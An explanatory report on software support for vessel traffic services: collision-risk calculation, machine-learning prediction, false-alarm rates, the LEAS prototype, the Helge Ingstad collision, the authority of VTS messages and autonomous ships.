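The product r·v is negative while the ships are getting closer. If it is positive, the time is negative, which means the ships have already passed their closest point. If both ships have the same course and speed, v is zero and the distance never changes, so software has to treat that case separately.

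Suppose ship A is heading north at 12 knots. Ship B is 3 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, heading west at 12 knots. With east written first and north second:

- r = (3, 4) nautical miles
- v = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12) knots
- r·v = −36 − 48 = −84, and |v|² = 144 + 144 = 288
- time = 84/288 of an hour, or 17.5 minutes
- relative position at that time = (3 − 3.5, 4 − 3.5) = (−0.5, 0.5)
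- distance = √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 nautical miles

B crosses ahead of A and passes about 1,300 metres away. If B is doing 10 knots instead, the ships pass about 470 metres apart after 19 minutes. At 9 knots they collide after 20 minutes. An officer on B who slowed down a little to be careful would therefore make the situation worse.

Small errors in the data matter for the same reason. If B is doing 12 knots but its true course is 5 degrees further south than the one the software uses, the ships pass 0.49 miles apart instead of 0.71. AIS also gives the position of an antenna, and the bow of a large ship may be 200 metres or more ahead of it. Unless the software corrects for this, ships shown 470 metres apart on the screen have less than that between their hulls.

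A bigger weakness is the assumption that both ships will keep going straight. Ships approaching a bend in a channel from opposite sides can appear to be on a collision course every time they meet, although both are about to turn. The assumption is usually safer in open water, but ships there still turn at waypoints and slow down for pilots. As Stach and Koch explain, operators currently deal with much of this by setting their alert limits by hand, and they need long experience of their own area to do it well.

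### What machine learning adds

Trajectory prediction replaces the straight line with a path learned from earlier voyages. In *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment*, Alam, Rodrigues-Jr and Spadon (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on about 2.5 million positions from 2,548 tanker tracks in the Gulf of St. Lawrence in Canada. The network predicts a ship's track up to three hours ahead from one hour of its positions, speeds and courses, and derived quantities such as acceleration and rate of turn. To look for collisions, the software selects every ship within twice the distance that the target ship covered in the past hour. It then forecasts all their tracks and flags any ship predicted to pass within 500 metres of the target.

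The network was more accurate than the five other neural networks in the comparison, but its predicted positions were still wrong by an average of 1.1 kilometres over one hour, 1.7 over two and 2.5 over three. In the worked example, the software warned that two ships would pass 226 metres apart in 101.6 minutes. Errors of that size are too large to distinguish a pass at 226 metres from one at 2 kilometres. An operator may be able to use such a forecast to choose which pair of ships to check again in an hour, but it is too inaccurate to justify calling a ship's bridge. Alam and colleagues also didn't compare the network with simple straight-line extrapolation, so it is unclear how much the network improves on that older method.

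Learning from past traffic has a further problem. A collision warning should show the operator what will happen if nobody acts, but in past traffic, when two ships came close, one of them usually turned. A network that learned this pattern perfectly would predict the turn and give no warning, even when the officer who should turn is asleep. The straight-line method is cruder, but it doesn't assume that either ship will turn.

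The second addition is detection of unusual movement. To determine which courses are normal in each cell of sea, the German prototype fits several bell curves to the courses in past AIS data, because a single curve would often be misleading. If half the ships in a cell go east and half go west, the average course might be south, even though no ship there steers south. With two curves, eastbound and westbound courses both count as normal, and a southbound ship stands out.

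This method needs a long, recent AIS record from the same waters. If a new wind farm has moved the shipping lane, the software will flag every ship on the new route until someone retrains it. The software also treats common behaviour as normal, whether or not it is safe. If ferries have cut the same corner for years, the software will not flag another ferry that does so.

Congestion forecasts estimate how many ships will be in a stretch of water at a given hour. They require current ships' destinations and months or years of traffic counts, ideally with tides, weather and port schedules. Crews enter their destination in AIS as free text. In 2023 the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which runs shared ship-monitoring services for EU governments, launched its first AI pilot service to interpret these entries. According to EMSA's *Another step in the development of AI applications in IMS*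 (2023), the service uses language-processing software to convert them to standard port codes. This corrects odd spellings and abbreviations, but not entries that the crew forgot to change after the last port.

Fusion combines data from the sensors into one picture. If a radar echo and an AIS report are close together and moving the same way, the software treats them as one ship, so the operator sees the radar's independent position with the name and type from AIS. Simple matching needs only limits on distance and speed, but a system that learns to match needs many examples of tracks that people have paired correctly. Software that recognises ships in camera images needs labelled pictures, including some taken at night, in rain and against the sun, because a system trained only on clear days may fail in those conditions, when operators rely on it most.

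### When AIS data is missing or false

All four methods depend on AIS to some degree, and a ship can stop transmitting. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from July 2009, when the chemical tanker *Maria M* was approaching an anchorage near Gothenburg in Sweden. At 22:06 a VTS operator plotted a radar track that was moving oddly and, because it had no AIS data, took it for a fishing vessel. About half an hour later the tanker's crew called to report that they had run aground. The investigators found several causes on board, including poor teamwork and crew who did not know their bridge equipment well. They also concluded that the operator should have reacted to the radar track, even though the ship was outside the VTS area.

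The operator had seen the unusual movement on radar, but he did not know the ship's identity, which would have shown him that the movement mattered. An anomaly detector that uses only AIS would have done worse, because it would have had no track to examine. One that also uses radar could have flagged the movement, but without the ship's type it would have had little basis for ranking a tanker above a fishing boat.

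Gaps in AIS data also affect training. Alam and colleagues removed ships moving at under half a knot and filled gaps of up to an hour with smooth curves. This is reasonable for learning how tankers usually move, but a network trained this way doesn't learn what ships do when they aren't transmitting.

False data can be worse than missing data, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. AIS normally takes its position from a satellite receiver on the ship. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the receiver calculates a wrong position and the AIS broadcasts it. In the earlier example, suppose that B is doing 10 knots and a false signal shifts its reported position half a mile west. The calculated distance at closest approach rises from 0.26 to 0.64 miles, and an alarm set at 500 metres does not sound. Marine & Industrial Report (2026) reported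 a 50% rise in cargo insurance premiums as spoofing disrupted shipping routes.

Radar is the obvious check on AIS positions, since interfering with a ship's satellite receiver doesn't move its radar echo. But if the echo and the AIS report are half a mile apart, the fusion software has to classify them as either one ship with a false position or two ships, one of which isn't transmitting. If it merges them and uses the AIS position, it discards the radar evidence that the position may be wrong. Showing both is safer, though it adds a lot of clutter in areas with many small boats.

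The rule that cancels alerts for maintenance vessels near wind farms is also vulnerable if the software takes a ship's type from the ship's own AIS message. Anyone who enters another kind of ship as a maintenance vessel, by accident or on purpose, can switch off the alert.

### Why most alarms are false

Even with perfect data, most collision alarms would probably be false, because dangerous encounters are rare. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 encounters between ships are dangerous, and the software detects 95% of those and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. For every 1,000 encounters, it will raise an average of 1.9 true alarms and about 20 false ones (2% of 998), so only about 9% of its alarms will be true.

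In general, if p is the share of encounters that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Even if the software caught every dangerous encounter, the share of true alarms would still be about 9%. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.19%. A supplier's advertised detection rate of 95% therefore tells a traffic centre very little about what share of its alarms will be true.

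The centre can also change the threshold, which is the distance or time at which the software raises an alarm. The figures below are invented to illustrate a real trade-off.

| Threshold | Dangerous encounters detected | False alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 encounters | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 5% | 52 | 4% |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 22 | 9% |
| Tight | 80% | 0.5% | 7 | 24% |

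The tight setting misses one dangerous encounter in five, compared with one in twenty at the medium setting. It still looks best to operators, because they get a third as many alarms and a larger share of them are useful. Operators will rarely notice the missed encounters, because most end harmlessly when an officer on one of the ships sees the other ship and turns.

The same thing makes false alarms hard to count. Suppose the software warns that A and B will pass 470 metres apart, and A's officer, who has had no call from the traffic centre, alters course in good time. The calculation was right, but the ships were never in much danger. Counting the warning as a false alarm makes the software look worse than it is, while counting it as a true one gives the software credit for a problem the officer solved without it.

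Thresholds can also be a nuisance, because an alarm may switch on and off every few seconds. With an alarm set at 500 metres, B sets it off at 10.0 knots, when the ships would pass at 474 metres, but not at 10.1 knots, when they would pass at 520 metres. AIS reports speed in steps of a tenth of a knot, so the smallest change in B's reported speed could switch the alarm on or off. One remedy is to raise the alarm at 500 metres and clear it only when the predicted distance exceeds, say, 700 metres.

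Unlike a threshold, a ranking puts encounters in order without hiding any. Stach and Koch cite two earlier proposals. One groups nearby ships into clusters and assigns each cluster a level of danger. The other gives each situation a score from 0 to 1, based on closest approach, the time left and the angle at which the ships meet. Someone still has to decide how to weigh these factors against each other. For example, a ranking by distance puts a pass at 0.26 miles in 19 minutes above one at 0.5 miles in 5 minutes, while a ranking by time reverses the order.

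An operator will still see many false alarms. If a centre has 1,000 encounters a day, 22 alarms amount to less than one an hour, and a team could easily check them all. But after months in which about nine alarms in ten were harmless, an operator may start to dismiss them more quickly or look at them later, which is known as alarm fatigue. Operators complained to Befort and colleagues that their current alerts were too generic, unsorted, unclear and too often trivial. These complaints show that the operators were irritated, but not how often anyone missed a real danger as a result.

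A correct alert can also come at a bad time. Praetorius and colleagues tested a planned digital assistant with four operators from two Swedish centres. The software had not been built yet, so the researchers triggered its messages by hand from another computer. While dealing with a ship that was dragging its anchor, one operator received a message that they had not looked at another area for 20 minutes. The message was correct and might have been useful on a quiet watch, but the operator's reaction was "I don't care about that".

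The operators also disliked looking away from the traffic to read a text box on another screen. They suggested showing each message beside the ship it concerned and keeping a list of past messages. They did not always agree with the assistant's suggestions or understand the reasons for them. Four people are too few to measure these effects, but the complaints are specific enough for a designer to act on.

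### The LEAS demonstrator

The German prototype, LEAS, is the most thoroughly documented attempt to solve these problems. Two Fraunhofer institutes, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the maritime institute at Wismar's university and the company Bergmann Marine worked on it from January 2022 to April 2025, funded by the German research ministry. They wanted to help traffic centres cope with a mix of conventional and autonomous ships and a growing shortage of skilled staff.

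LEAS has four layers: data sources, a fusion module that combines their data into one record for each ship, analysis modules that read these records and add their findings, and an interface that displays the result. Because the analysis modules share these records, each can use the others' findings. For example, a speech module can transcribe radio calls and attach them to the ships concerned. If two ships have agreed by radio to pass "green to green" (starboard to starboard), that would explain a manoeuvre that otherwise looks wrong, because ships meeting head-on normally pass port to port.

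The main analysis module is an expert system, a program that applies written rules. Machine learning supplies some of the values in the rules, such as the normal range of courses in each cell. About once a second, the module checks the traffic and adds or removes "situations". It works out which ship in each pair has to give way under COLREG, and calculates the closest approach of ships to each other and to fixed objects such as buoys. It takes the outlines of wind farms, anchorages, shallow water and military areas from electronic charts. The whole system ran on one laptop.

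The team originally planned for LEAS to suggest ways of resolving a dangerous situation. After discussions with operators and other experts, they decided that it should not propose a specific manoeuvre. It shows the information that matters for the type of situation and leaves the solution to the operator. LEAS therefore does less than the project's title, which refers to recommendations for decisions, might suggest. This also avoids the risk that an operator passes on a manoeuvre that the software calculated without the information available to the ship's master.

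LEAS appears on its own screen, next to the existing traffic display. The designers kept the layout sparse and put details in collapsible menus. They tried out drafts with ten operators at Warnemünde and Travemünde in early 2024, and held a workshop with operators in Finland that summer.

The final test took place at the two German centres in March and April 2025. Twelve working operators took part in sessions of three to four hours, and three operators ran out of time. They used a traffic simulator with LEAS beside it, while a researcher played the voices on the radio. There were three scenarios of about 20 minutes each, two in the German Bight and one off Warnemünde. In the first scenario, the operators got only a brief introduction and thought aloud as they explored the system. The researchers also froze the scenarios at certain points and asked questions about the traffic and the alerts.

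The operators found the system clearly laid out and easy to learn. They said they could identify dangerous situations quickly, which they mostly could not say of their current software. They also welcomed new alerts, such as one for a ship in a restricted area. Ten of them completed a standard usability questionnaire, and the average for every scale was between 4 and 6, in the positive part of the range. Their main complaint was about missing functions. They could not measure distances or calculate the closest point of approach for any two ships they chose, and they wanted more filters and settings. The designers had left out some functions on purpose because the existing display already had them.

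The test also showed that some operators knew little about the dangers of jamming and spoofing. Better software alone won't fix that. An operator who doesn't know that a ship's reported position can be false has little reason to question a screen that shows no warnings.

These are good results for an interface, but they don't show that LEAS prevents collisions or even that operators notice danger sooner with it. Befort and colleagues expect it to reduce detection time, and suggest that it might eventually shorten training and reduce the sea experience operators need. They report no reaction times and no comparison with the same operators using only their existing system. Neither they nor Stach and Koch give a false alarm rate. The participants came from the two centres that had helped to shape the design, so they may have judged it more favourably than other operators would.

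The scenarios are poorly suited to studying alarm fatigue. Each packed various dangerous situations into about 20 minutes, so a large share of the alarms was bound to be true. In real work, an operator may go days without a dangerous encounter. The Swedish operators likewise said that events in their own test came much closer together than in normal work. A better test would run LEAS silently alongside the existing system at a real centre for several months, record every alert, and have experienced operators judge a sample of the alerts later. They would also review a sample of the traffic that raised no alert.

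### What is in service and what is still on trial

LEAS is not in operational use. The partners plan a follow-up project to turn it into a full traffic system. Some ideas from LEAS may also reach German operators through IBM, which has been developing new systems for the country's traffic centres since 2024. The LEAS team has shown IBM part of its results.

EMSA's services are operational, but they do a different job from a traffic centre's collision alarm. Its Automated Behaviour Monitoring service checks ship positions for patterns of interest to national authorities and alerts them to any it finds. In 2025, EMSA counted 1,304 active algorithms in the service and 8,592 users of its maritime services as a whole. These numbers show that people rely on automated alerts on a large scale, but not how accurate the alerts are or how many of the algorithms use machine learning. In a May 2026 interview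 with Naftika Chronika, a Greek shipping publication, EMSA said it was still looking into machine learning for sorting and linking incoming data, which suggests that most of the existing algorithms are conventional rules.

According to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU restructures EMSA sharpening its maritime situational awareness role*, a new EU regulation expands EMSA's role by giving it a clearer legal basis for a 24-hour monitoring centre. Its stated concerns include suspicious transfers between ships and interference with AIS. The law firm also notes that EMSA had been piloting an "AI Maritime Awareness" component by 2023. Sanctions and smuggling are a large part of this work. An alert that leads to an inspection in port can still be useful hours late, but a collision warning cannot be that late.

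Singapore has gone further towards using AI for collision warning itself. Its port has more than 1,000 vessels at any one time, and one arrives or leaves every two to three minutes, according to GovInsider's *How Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority is crafting the vessel management system*. In 2024 the port authority, MPA, chose Kongsberg Norcontrol, Tidalis and Wärtsilä to build competing prototypes of a new traffic management system. Shipping Australia's *Singapore to deploy A.I. to boost navigational safety* (2024) lists the system's planned features, including data analysis to find traffic hotspots and machine learning to predict collisions.

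All three companies had delivered their prototypes by July 2025. In its annual report for that year, MPA states that it used them to test functions and ways of working in simulated scenarios, and that it expects safety benefits once the system is operational. The report includes no detection or false alarm rates. MPA did put wider camera coverage into service in 2025, which lets staff confirm by eye what radar and AIS show. The cameras would be a useful check on a false AIS position, with or without AI. MPA also planned to expand trials of uncrewed boats from the second half of 2026, some with AI-enabled sensors for patrols and detecting anomalies.

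In a trial in Singapore, the Japanese shipping company NYK sent a ship's voyage plan directly to the prototypes, Shipping Australia reports. Using the planned route is a simpler way to predict a ship's next turn than inferring it from thousands of old tracks. The plan can still be out of date, and it won't include a sudden turn to avoid a fishing boat. But a ship that departs from its own declared route is a much clearer warning sign than one that departs from what other ships usually do.

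Befort and colleagues wrote that they knew of no comparable decision support for shore-based monitoring elsewhere during their project. The similar Swedish and Singaporean work was under way at the same time, but none of the three projects had published results from live traffic.

*What If Simulation to support VTS* (Kleinert, DLR, 2026) proposes a tool for use after an alarm. The operator would copy the current traffic picture, change one ship's speed or course and watch a fast simulation of the result. In the earlier example, the simulation would show that raising B's speed from 10 to 12 knots increases the passing distance from 0.26 to 0.71 miles. The tool is still a concept, and the operator would remain responsible for deciding whether to call the ship.

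## Advice and instruction: the authority of a vessel traffic service

A VTS operator who calls a ship has to decide how strongly to word the message. The operator can raise a concern about a crossing ferry as information, a warning, advice or an instruction, and the choice affects how free the master is to do something else. IMO's standard phrases for marine radio include a word for each type, which the speaker can say first so that a listener with limited English knows what kind of message is coming.

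| Message | What the sender is doing | Example | What the master has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reporting observed facts | "A ferry is crossing from your starboard side" | Decide whether it matters |
| Warning | Pointing out a danger | "Risk of collision with the ferry" | Pay attention at once, then decide what to do |
| Advice | Recommending an action | "Pass astern of the ferry" | Consider it carefully, but remain free to refuse |
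| Instruction | Giving an order with legal authority behind it | "Do not enter the fairway before the ferry is clear" | Comply, or report the safety reason for not complying |

### Where the power to instruct comes from

The international basis for VTS is regulation V/12 of the SOLAS convention. AMSA, the Australian regulator, explains in *Australian legislative framework for VTS* that governments may set up a VTS where they think the traffic volume or degree of risk justifies one, and must follow IMO's guidelines wherever possible. A government can make participation compulsory only within its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The power to give a particular ship an order comes from national law, so the same radio message may legally bind a master in one country but not in another.

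The current VTS guidelines, IMO resolution A.1158(32) from 2021, replaced guidelines from 1997. Under them, a VTS should provide information or issue advice, warnings and instructions as it finds necessary, and ships should take these into account. In IMO's *Draft Assembly resolution*, Australia, Brazil, China and other States argued that parts of the 1997 text had become ambiguous or subjective, and that governments, VTS authorities and mariners interpreted them differently. Such differences are a practical problem for a master who may pass through several countries' VTS areas in a week.

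IALA, the International Organization for Marine Aids to Navigation, writes working guidance based on these general rules. It revised *Provision of a VTS* (2021) to match the resolution, and its *Operational procedures for delivering VTS* (2024) is meant to help centres work in the same way worldwide.

IALA also has a separate guideline on decision support tools, G1110. IALA's draft guideline from December 2024, *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024), describes such tools as helping staff manage known risks, give timely information, manage traffic and respond to unsafe situations. It groups them with radar and AIS as ways for the centre to stay aware of the traffic, and treats contact with ships as a separate capability. Under that division, software may recommend that a ship slow down, but the operator is responsible for what the centre transmits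 by radio.

### What stays with the master

IMO's first VTS guidelines, from 1985, already left decisions about navigation and manoeuvring to the ship's master, according to IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*. Because those decisions belong to the master, instructions have traditionally stated a result and let the ship decide how to achieve it. A centre might tell a ship to "stay north of the buoy until the tanker has passed", but it would not normally tell it to "steer 010 and reduce to six knots", because the master or pilot chooses the course and speed.

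The people on board know things about their ship that the operator cannot see. A deeply loaded ship may need more than a mile to stop, and one that slows down in a strong cross-wind may stop answering its rudder. An instruction that states a result also stays valid longer than one that states a method, because an operator who orders a course has to keep watching that ship and order a new course as the wind, current and traffic change. A single operator usually has a whole sector to look after.

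An instruction that specifies only a result leaves the master fewer choices of method as time runs out. A ship two miles from the buoy can stay north of it by slowing, turning or anchoring, but a ship 300 metres away may have only one way to comply. Operators who want to respect the master's judgement therefore have to notice the problem early enough to call while the master still has options.

### The Helge Ingstad and the Sola TS

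In the early hours of 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the tanker *Sola TS* outside the Sture oil terminal in the Hjeltefjord, in western Norway. Seven of the 137 people on the frigate had minor injuries, and the ship later ran aground and sank. Both ships had reported to the VTS centre at Fedje. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN) led the investigation, and its *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) covers events up to the impact.

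The frigate was heading south at 17 to 18 knots. Its AIS was receiving other ships' signals but not transmitting its own.

| Time | Minutes before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:38 | 83 | The frigate's officer of the watch phones Fedje and gives the planned route through the Hjeltefjord |
| 02:40 | 81 | The Fedje operator logs the call and sees a radar echo that is probably the frigate |
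| 02:50 | 71 | The frigate enters the VTS area, and the operator does not plot it; at about the same time, a pilot boards the tanker |
| 03:40 | 21 | During a change of watch, the frigate's officers see a brightly lit object that seems to lie still near the terminal |
| 03:45 | 16 | The pilot reports to Fedje that the tanker is leaving |
| 03:55 | 6 | A new officer takes over the watch on the frigate |
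| 03:57 | 4 | The pilot notices a southbound ship on the radar |
| 04:00:45 | 0.5 | The frigate's officer realises that the object is a moving ship and tries to avoid it |
| 04:01:15 | 0 | The ships collide |

The times from 03:40 to 03:57 are less certain than the others because they come from a retelling on the gCaptain mariners' forum, *Tanker Sola and Norwegian navy frigate Helga Ingstad collide off Norway*. According to the trade website Naval Technology, the tanker's crew stopped the engines and again asked the frigate to change course when the ships were within 500 metres of each other. At 17.5 knots, the frigate would have covered that distance in about 55 seconds even if the tanker had been stationary.

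By 03:45, the Fedje operator had the frigate's name and route, a radar echo that fitted them, and the pilot's report that a loaded tanker was setting out into the same fjord. This was enough to foresee that the two ships would meet. But the phone call was by then more than an hour old, and the radar display did not connect it with the tanker.

Plotting would have made that connection easier. When an operator plots an echo, the system follows it and calculates its course and speed. Operators at Fedje normally plotted each ship that entered the area, but they had to remember to do it. A forgotten plot seldom matters much because AIS usually makes up for it. The frigate, however, sailed about 20 nautical miles through the area without being plotted.

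AIBN concluded that Fedje had not followed the frigate's passage, had not given either ship relevant information in time, and had not organised the traffic so that the tanker could leave safely. It traced these failures to the Norwegian Coastal Administration, which runs the centre and had not set up adequate safeguards for monitoring traffic. The system's automatic plotting, warnings and alarms also did not suit the operators' work. AIBN recommended that the Administration review staffing, tasks and technical aids, and improve how it informs other ships when a tanker leaves.

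Nine of the 15 recommendations went to the Navy. One was to work with the Coastal Administration on guidelines for Warship AIS, a naval mode that would very probably have shown the frigate's details on Fedje's screens. The two organisations had discussed using it, but the talks lapsed before they agreed on any guidelines.

### What better software could have prevented

The operator's failure to plot the echo is the easiest failure to prevent, because software can start tracking every sizeable echo that crosses the boundary. Software could also have prompted the operator to name this echo, because the log included a call from a frigate about to arrive from the north, and ten minutes later an echo without AIS crossed the northern boundary.

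A check triggered by the tanker's departure would probably have helped more than an alarm based on the closest point of approach, because it would have given more time. The tanker had no course to project until it left its berth, and the prediction would have kept changing while it turned and gathered speed. A stable alarm might have come only in the last few minutes. When the pilot reported at 03:45, software could have listed every ship due to pass the terminal in the next half hour. The frigate was then less than five miles away, which left 16 minutes to hold the tanker back or call the frigate.

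Software at Fedje could not have corrected the frigate crew's belief that the lights belonged to a stationary object. The tanker had its forward deck lights on, which made its navigation lights and the flashes of its signal lamp hard to see. The frigate's crew were training two people on the bridge and made little use of radar or AIS to check the fairway. A call at 03:50 about an outbound tanker might have changed their minds, but it would have come during a change of watch, and someone would still have had to connect the tanker with the lights. The tanker's crew and pilot tried to warn the frigate directly but did not succeed in time.

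### When the recommendation is wrong

The Fedje operator had too little help from software, but a tool can also give too much if it recommends an action without all the relevant information. The German LEAS team avoided this by not proposing manoeuvres. The digital assistant that Praetorius and colleagues tested in Sweden did suggest solutions, and in some scenarios it then acted by itself.

Suppose ship X and a ferry meet as ships A and B did in the earlier example. X is heading north at 12 knots and the ferry west at 9, so they will collide in 20 minutes if nothing changes. The tool recommends that X slow to 9 knots, which would let the ferry pass 0.71 miles away. The operator agrees and radios the advice.

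From the bridge, the master can see a small wooden boat that the centre cannot detect, because it has no AIS and its radar echo is too faint. The boat is 1 mile west and 1.5 miles north of X and is heading east at 6 knots. If X slows to 9 knots at once, it will hit the boat in ten minutes. If X stays at 12 knots, it will cross ahead of the boat with about 400 metres to spare.

The master should refuse the advice for now, but the tool was right about the ferry and waiting has a cost. If X holds its speed for ten minutes and then slows to 9 knots, the ferry passes 0.35 miles away instead of 0.71. There is a better answer if X has room to turn. A 30-degree turn to starboard at 12 knots takes X behind the ferry at a distance of 1.6 miles and keeps it a full mile from the boat. (All these figures ignore the time a ship needs to slow down or turn.)

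"Pass astern of the ferry" would have left the master free to choose that turn, while "Reduce to nine knots" discourages it, although both messages deal with the same danger. Stating a result is therefore a courtesy to the master that also protects the ship against whatever the tool and the operator have missed.

The recommendation also gains authority when the operator relays it by radio. The 9 knots on the operator's screen is the output of a program that may be missing data, but the master hears it as the considered view of an official centre that can see the whole area. The master may not know that software chose the speed, and may assume that the operator has compared it with other options. The operator may assume that the master will check it before acting, in which case nobody has compared the options. If the operator opens with "instruction", the master also has to justify a refusal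 over a busy radio channel while X gets closer to the boat.

The Swedish test gives some reason to worry about this. Despite their doubts about the assistant, the operators thought that suggestions for resolving a situation would be valuable under great stress, which is when an operator has the least time to check them. One participant felt that the assistant was delegating tasks to the operator, when the operator should have been able to give tasks to the assistant.

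An operator can limit the problem by passing on the reason and asking a question: "Ferry on your starboard side, risk of collision in 20 minutes. What are your intentions?" The centre would then learn about the boat from the master's answer. This takes perhaps half a minute longer than relaying the speed. X has time for that, but the two ships in the Hjeltefjord did not, because they were 500 metres apart.

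### Should the shore have more control?

An air traffic controller tells pilots which heading and height to fly, and in normal circumstances they have to comply. There is a reasonable case for giving VTS more of this kind of authority. IALA recognises that a VTS often has more information and a better picture of the traffic than any single ship in its area. Its *Future VTS discussion paper* considers how centres might take a more proactive role and whether the legal framework would need to change. The Hjeltefjord collision seems to support the case for more authority, since each ship had only some of the information and the centre could have combined it.

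But the same collision shows that more authority would do little for a centre that is not following the traffic. Fedje's operator had not plotted the frigate's radar echo, and the power to order the frigate onto a new course would not have changed that.

Ships are also harder to direct from a distance than aircraft. In most controlled airspace, controllers know about every aircraft and can separate them by height. Ships share one surface with yachts and fishing boats that may not transmit anything, and how a ship responds to an order depends on depth, wind and cargo. Even in aviation, international rules now make it clear that pilots should follow an on-board collision warning over a controller's order. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's order to descend although their on-board warning was to climb.

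The argument for shore control is strongest for decisions about which ships sail and when. Holding the *Sola TS* at its berth for 20 minutes would have kept the ships apart without anyone ashore choosing a course for either of them. If the centre had been wrong about the frigate, the mistake would have delayed the tanker by 20 minutes. A wrong course in a narrow fjord can put a ship aground, and the people on board are better able to recognise that danger in advance.

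### Who answers when nobody is aboard

This assumes that someone is on the bridge to hear the call. The MASS Code has no chapter on radiocommunications, so its provisions on command and remote operation have to settle who responds on an uncrewed ship. In these, IMO calls for one human master to be responsible for the ship at any given time. The master may be in a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several people may hold the role in turn during a voyage. A VTS counts as a "third party", which deals with the ship but takes no part in operating it.

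Under the Code, remote operators should be able to communicate through the ship. A VTS operator would call on VHF, the short-range radio band that ships and ports use for voice. The ship's radio would receive the call, a data link would carry it ashore, and the remote operator's reply would return by the same route. The reply could sound like any other to the VTS operator and nearby ships.

If the data link fails, a call from the VTS reaches the ship but not its remote operators. The ship should then enter a fallback state when necessary, and notify its remote operators and any crew. The VTS operator also needs to know, because a ship that stops in a fairway affects other traffic. IALA therefore wants VTS centres to be able to receive information directly from the remote operations centre when its link to the ship is down.

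IALA also wants the VTS operator's display to show who is in command of each ship and how to reach that person. The Code covers part of this by calling for a clear indication, both on board and in the remote centre, of where control lies. It also asks for enough time and suitable procedures when command passes between masters. But if one master agrees to wait for a ferry and the next takes over without being told, the VTS operator will be relying on an agreement that the new master doesn't know about.

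IALA wrote its draft before the Code was final and expected IMO to adopt the Code in the first half of 2025. IMO adopted it about a year later than that. Singapore's planned trials of uncrewed boats would be a good chance to test these arrangements in real traffic.

### What a centre can send as data

Everyone on a shared VHF channel can hear both sides of a conversation. If the centre asks ship X by voice to wait for a ferry and X agrees, the ferry's master knows it too. If they exchange the same messages as data, the ferry's master may see only that X is slowing down and have to guess why. Data does avoid problems with accents and poor reception, and an autonomous ship does not need a human voice to receive a message. IALA suggests that centres may need to send some messages both by voice and as data, with the same meaning in each.

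In May 2026 IMO adopted performance standards for the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), which combines AIS with extra channels for messages by radio and satellite. Changes to SOLAS due to take effect on 1 January 2028 would allow ships to carry VDES instead of a plain AIS unit. The equipment should be able to exchange data with little crew involvement and verify digital signatures. A valid signature confirms who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but the contents could still be false. For example, a ship with a spoofed satellite navigation receiver could sign and send a false position.

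Facts such as a closed channel or a new berth time are easier to send as data than orders. A centre could send a revised route straight to the ship, but under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should not use a new or changed voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. It is less clear whether the software should treat a message such as "slow to nine knots" as a change of plan or as information for avoiding a collision.

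The sender also needs to know that the message has got through. The Swedish operators preferred voice for anything urgent, because a reply on the radio gives clues about whether the crew has understood. One said that with a text message, the wrong person "may just push acknowledge". They wanted the display to show whether a message had been sent, received or acknowledged. For an autonomous ship, an acknowledgement may show only that the software could read the message. A change in the radar track would be better evidence that the ship is complying, but the change takes time to appear.

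An operator in Praetorius and colleagues' study suggested that a digital agent ashore might be the best partner for an autonomous ship. That could work well for position reports and arrival times, but for collision avoidance it would depend on what each program can detect. If the ship's sensors had also missed the wooden boat, the two programs could agree on 9 knots within a second, and each would register the other's agreement as confirmation.

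## Autonomous navigation and what ship trials have shown

Without an officer keeping a visual lookout, an autonomous ship has to find the wooden boat with its own sensors. It must then work out where the boat and the ferry are going, choose a manoeuvre that clears both, and carry it out. Several ships with such systems are now in commercial service, but nearly all still carry a crew who can take over.

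### From the sensors to the rudder

An autonomous ship must first sense its surroundings. Besides radar and AIS, it can use cameras to find small craft that neither detects. COLREG requires a lookout by hearing as well as sight, according to the official text in the Irish Statute Book's *Collision Regulations (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order, 1984* (1984). A ship with nobody on the bridge therefore needs microphones to pick up fog signals.

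Next, the software combines the data on each object and classifies it, because a ship's duties depend on what it has met. A motor vessel approaching from the left normally has to give way, but a vessel with its fishing nets out does not. If the software mistakes the fishing vessel for an ordinary motorboat, the ship will hold its course on the false assumption that the other vessel will turn.

The software then predicts where each object will go, usually by assuming constant course and speed and adding a margin for error. It chooses a manoeuvre and sends a course and speed to the autopilot and engine. The ship may respond slowly. The simulations in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) include a type of ship that is 305 metres long and can change speed by at most 0.0127 metres per second every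 second. At that rate, it needs about eight minutes and 1,500 metres to stop from 12 knots.

Commercial systems follow much the same sequence. *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), from the Japanese shipping company NYK, describes a system for a new car carrier that recognises objects in camera images, analyses radar targets, displays collision risks, plans a route to avoid them and steers the ship. The crew supervises and can switch to manual control immediately.

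Later steps can't make up for an object that the sensors missed. If a boat isn't in the planner's data, the planner can route the ship straight into it.

### A crossing, step by step

The velocity obstacle method is a common way to choose a manoeuvre. It finds every combination of course and speed that would bring the ship too close to another, and picks from the rest.

Take the earlier crossing. Ship A is heading north at 12 knots, and ship B is 3 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, heading west at 9 knots. They will collide in 20 minutes. Suppose A's software has to keep them at least a mile apart:

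1. It draws a circle with a radius of one mile around B, which is 5 miles away.
2. It subtracts B's velocity from A's, which gives (9, 12) knots. This is A's movement relative to B, and it points straight at B, 36.9 degrees to the right of north.
3. It draws the two lines from A that just touch the circle. They lie 11.5 degrees either side of B, since the sine of that angle is 1/5. Any relative movement between the two lines brings the ships within a mile of each other.
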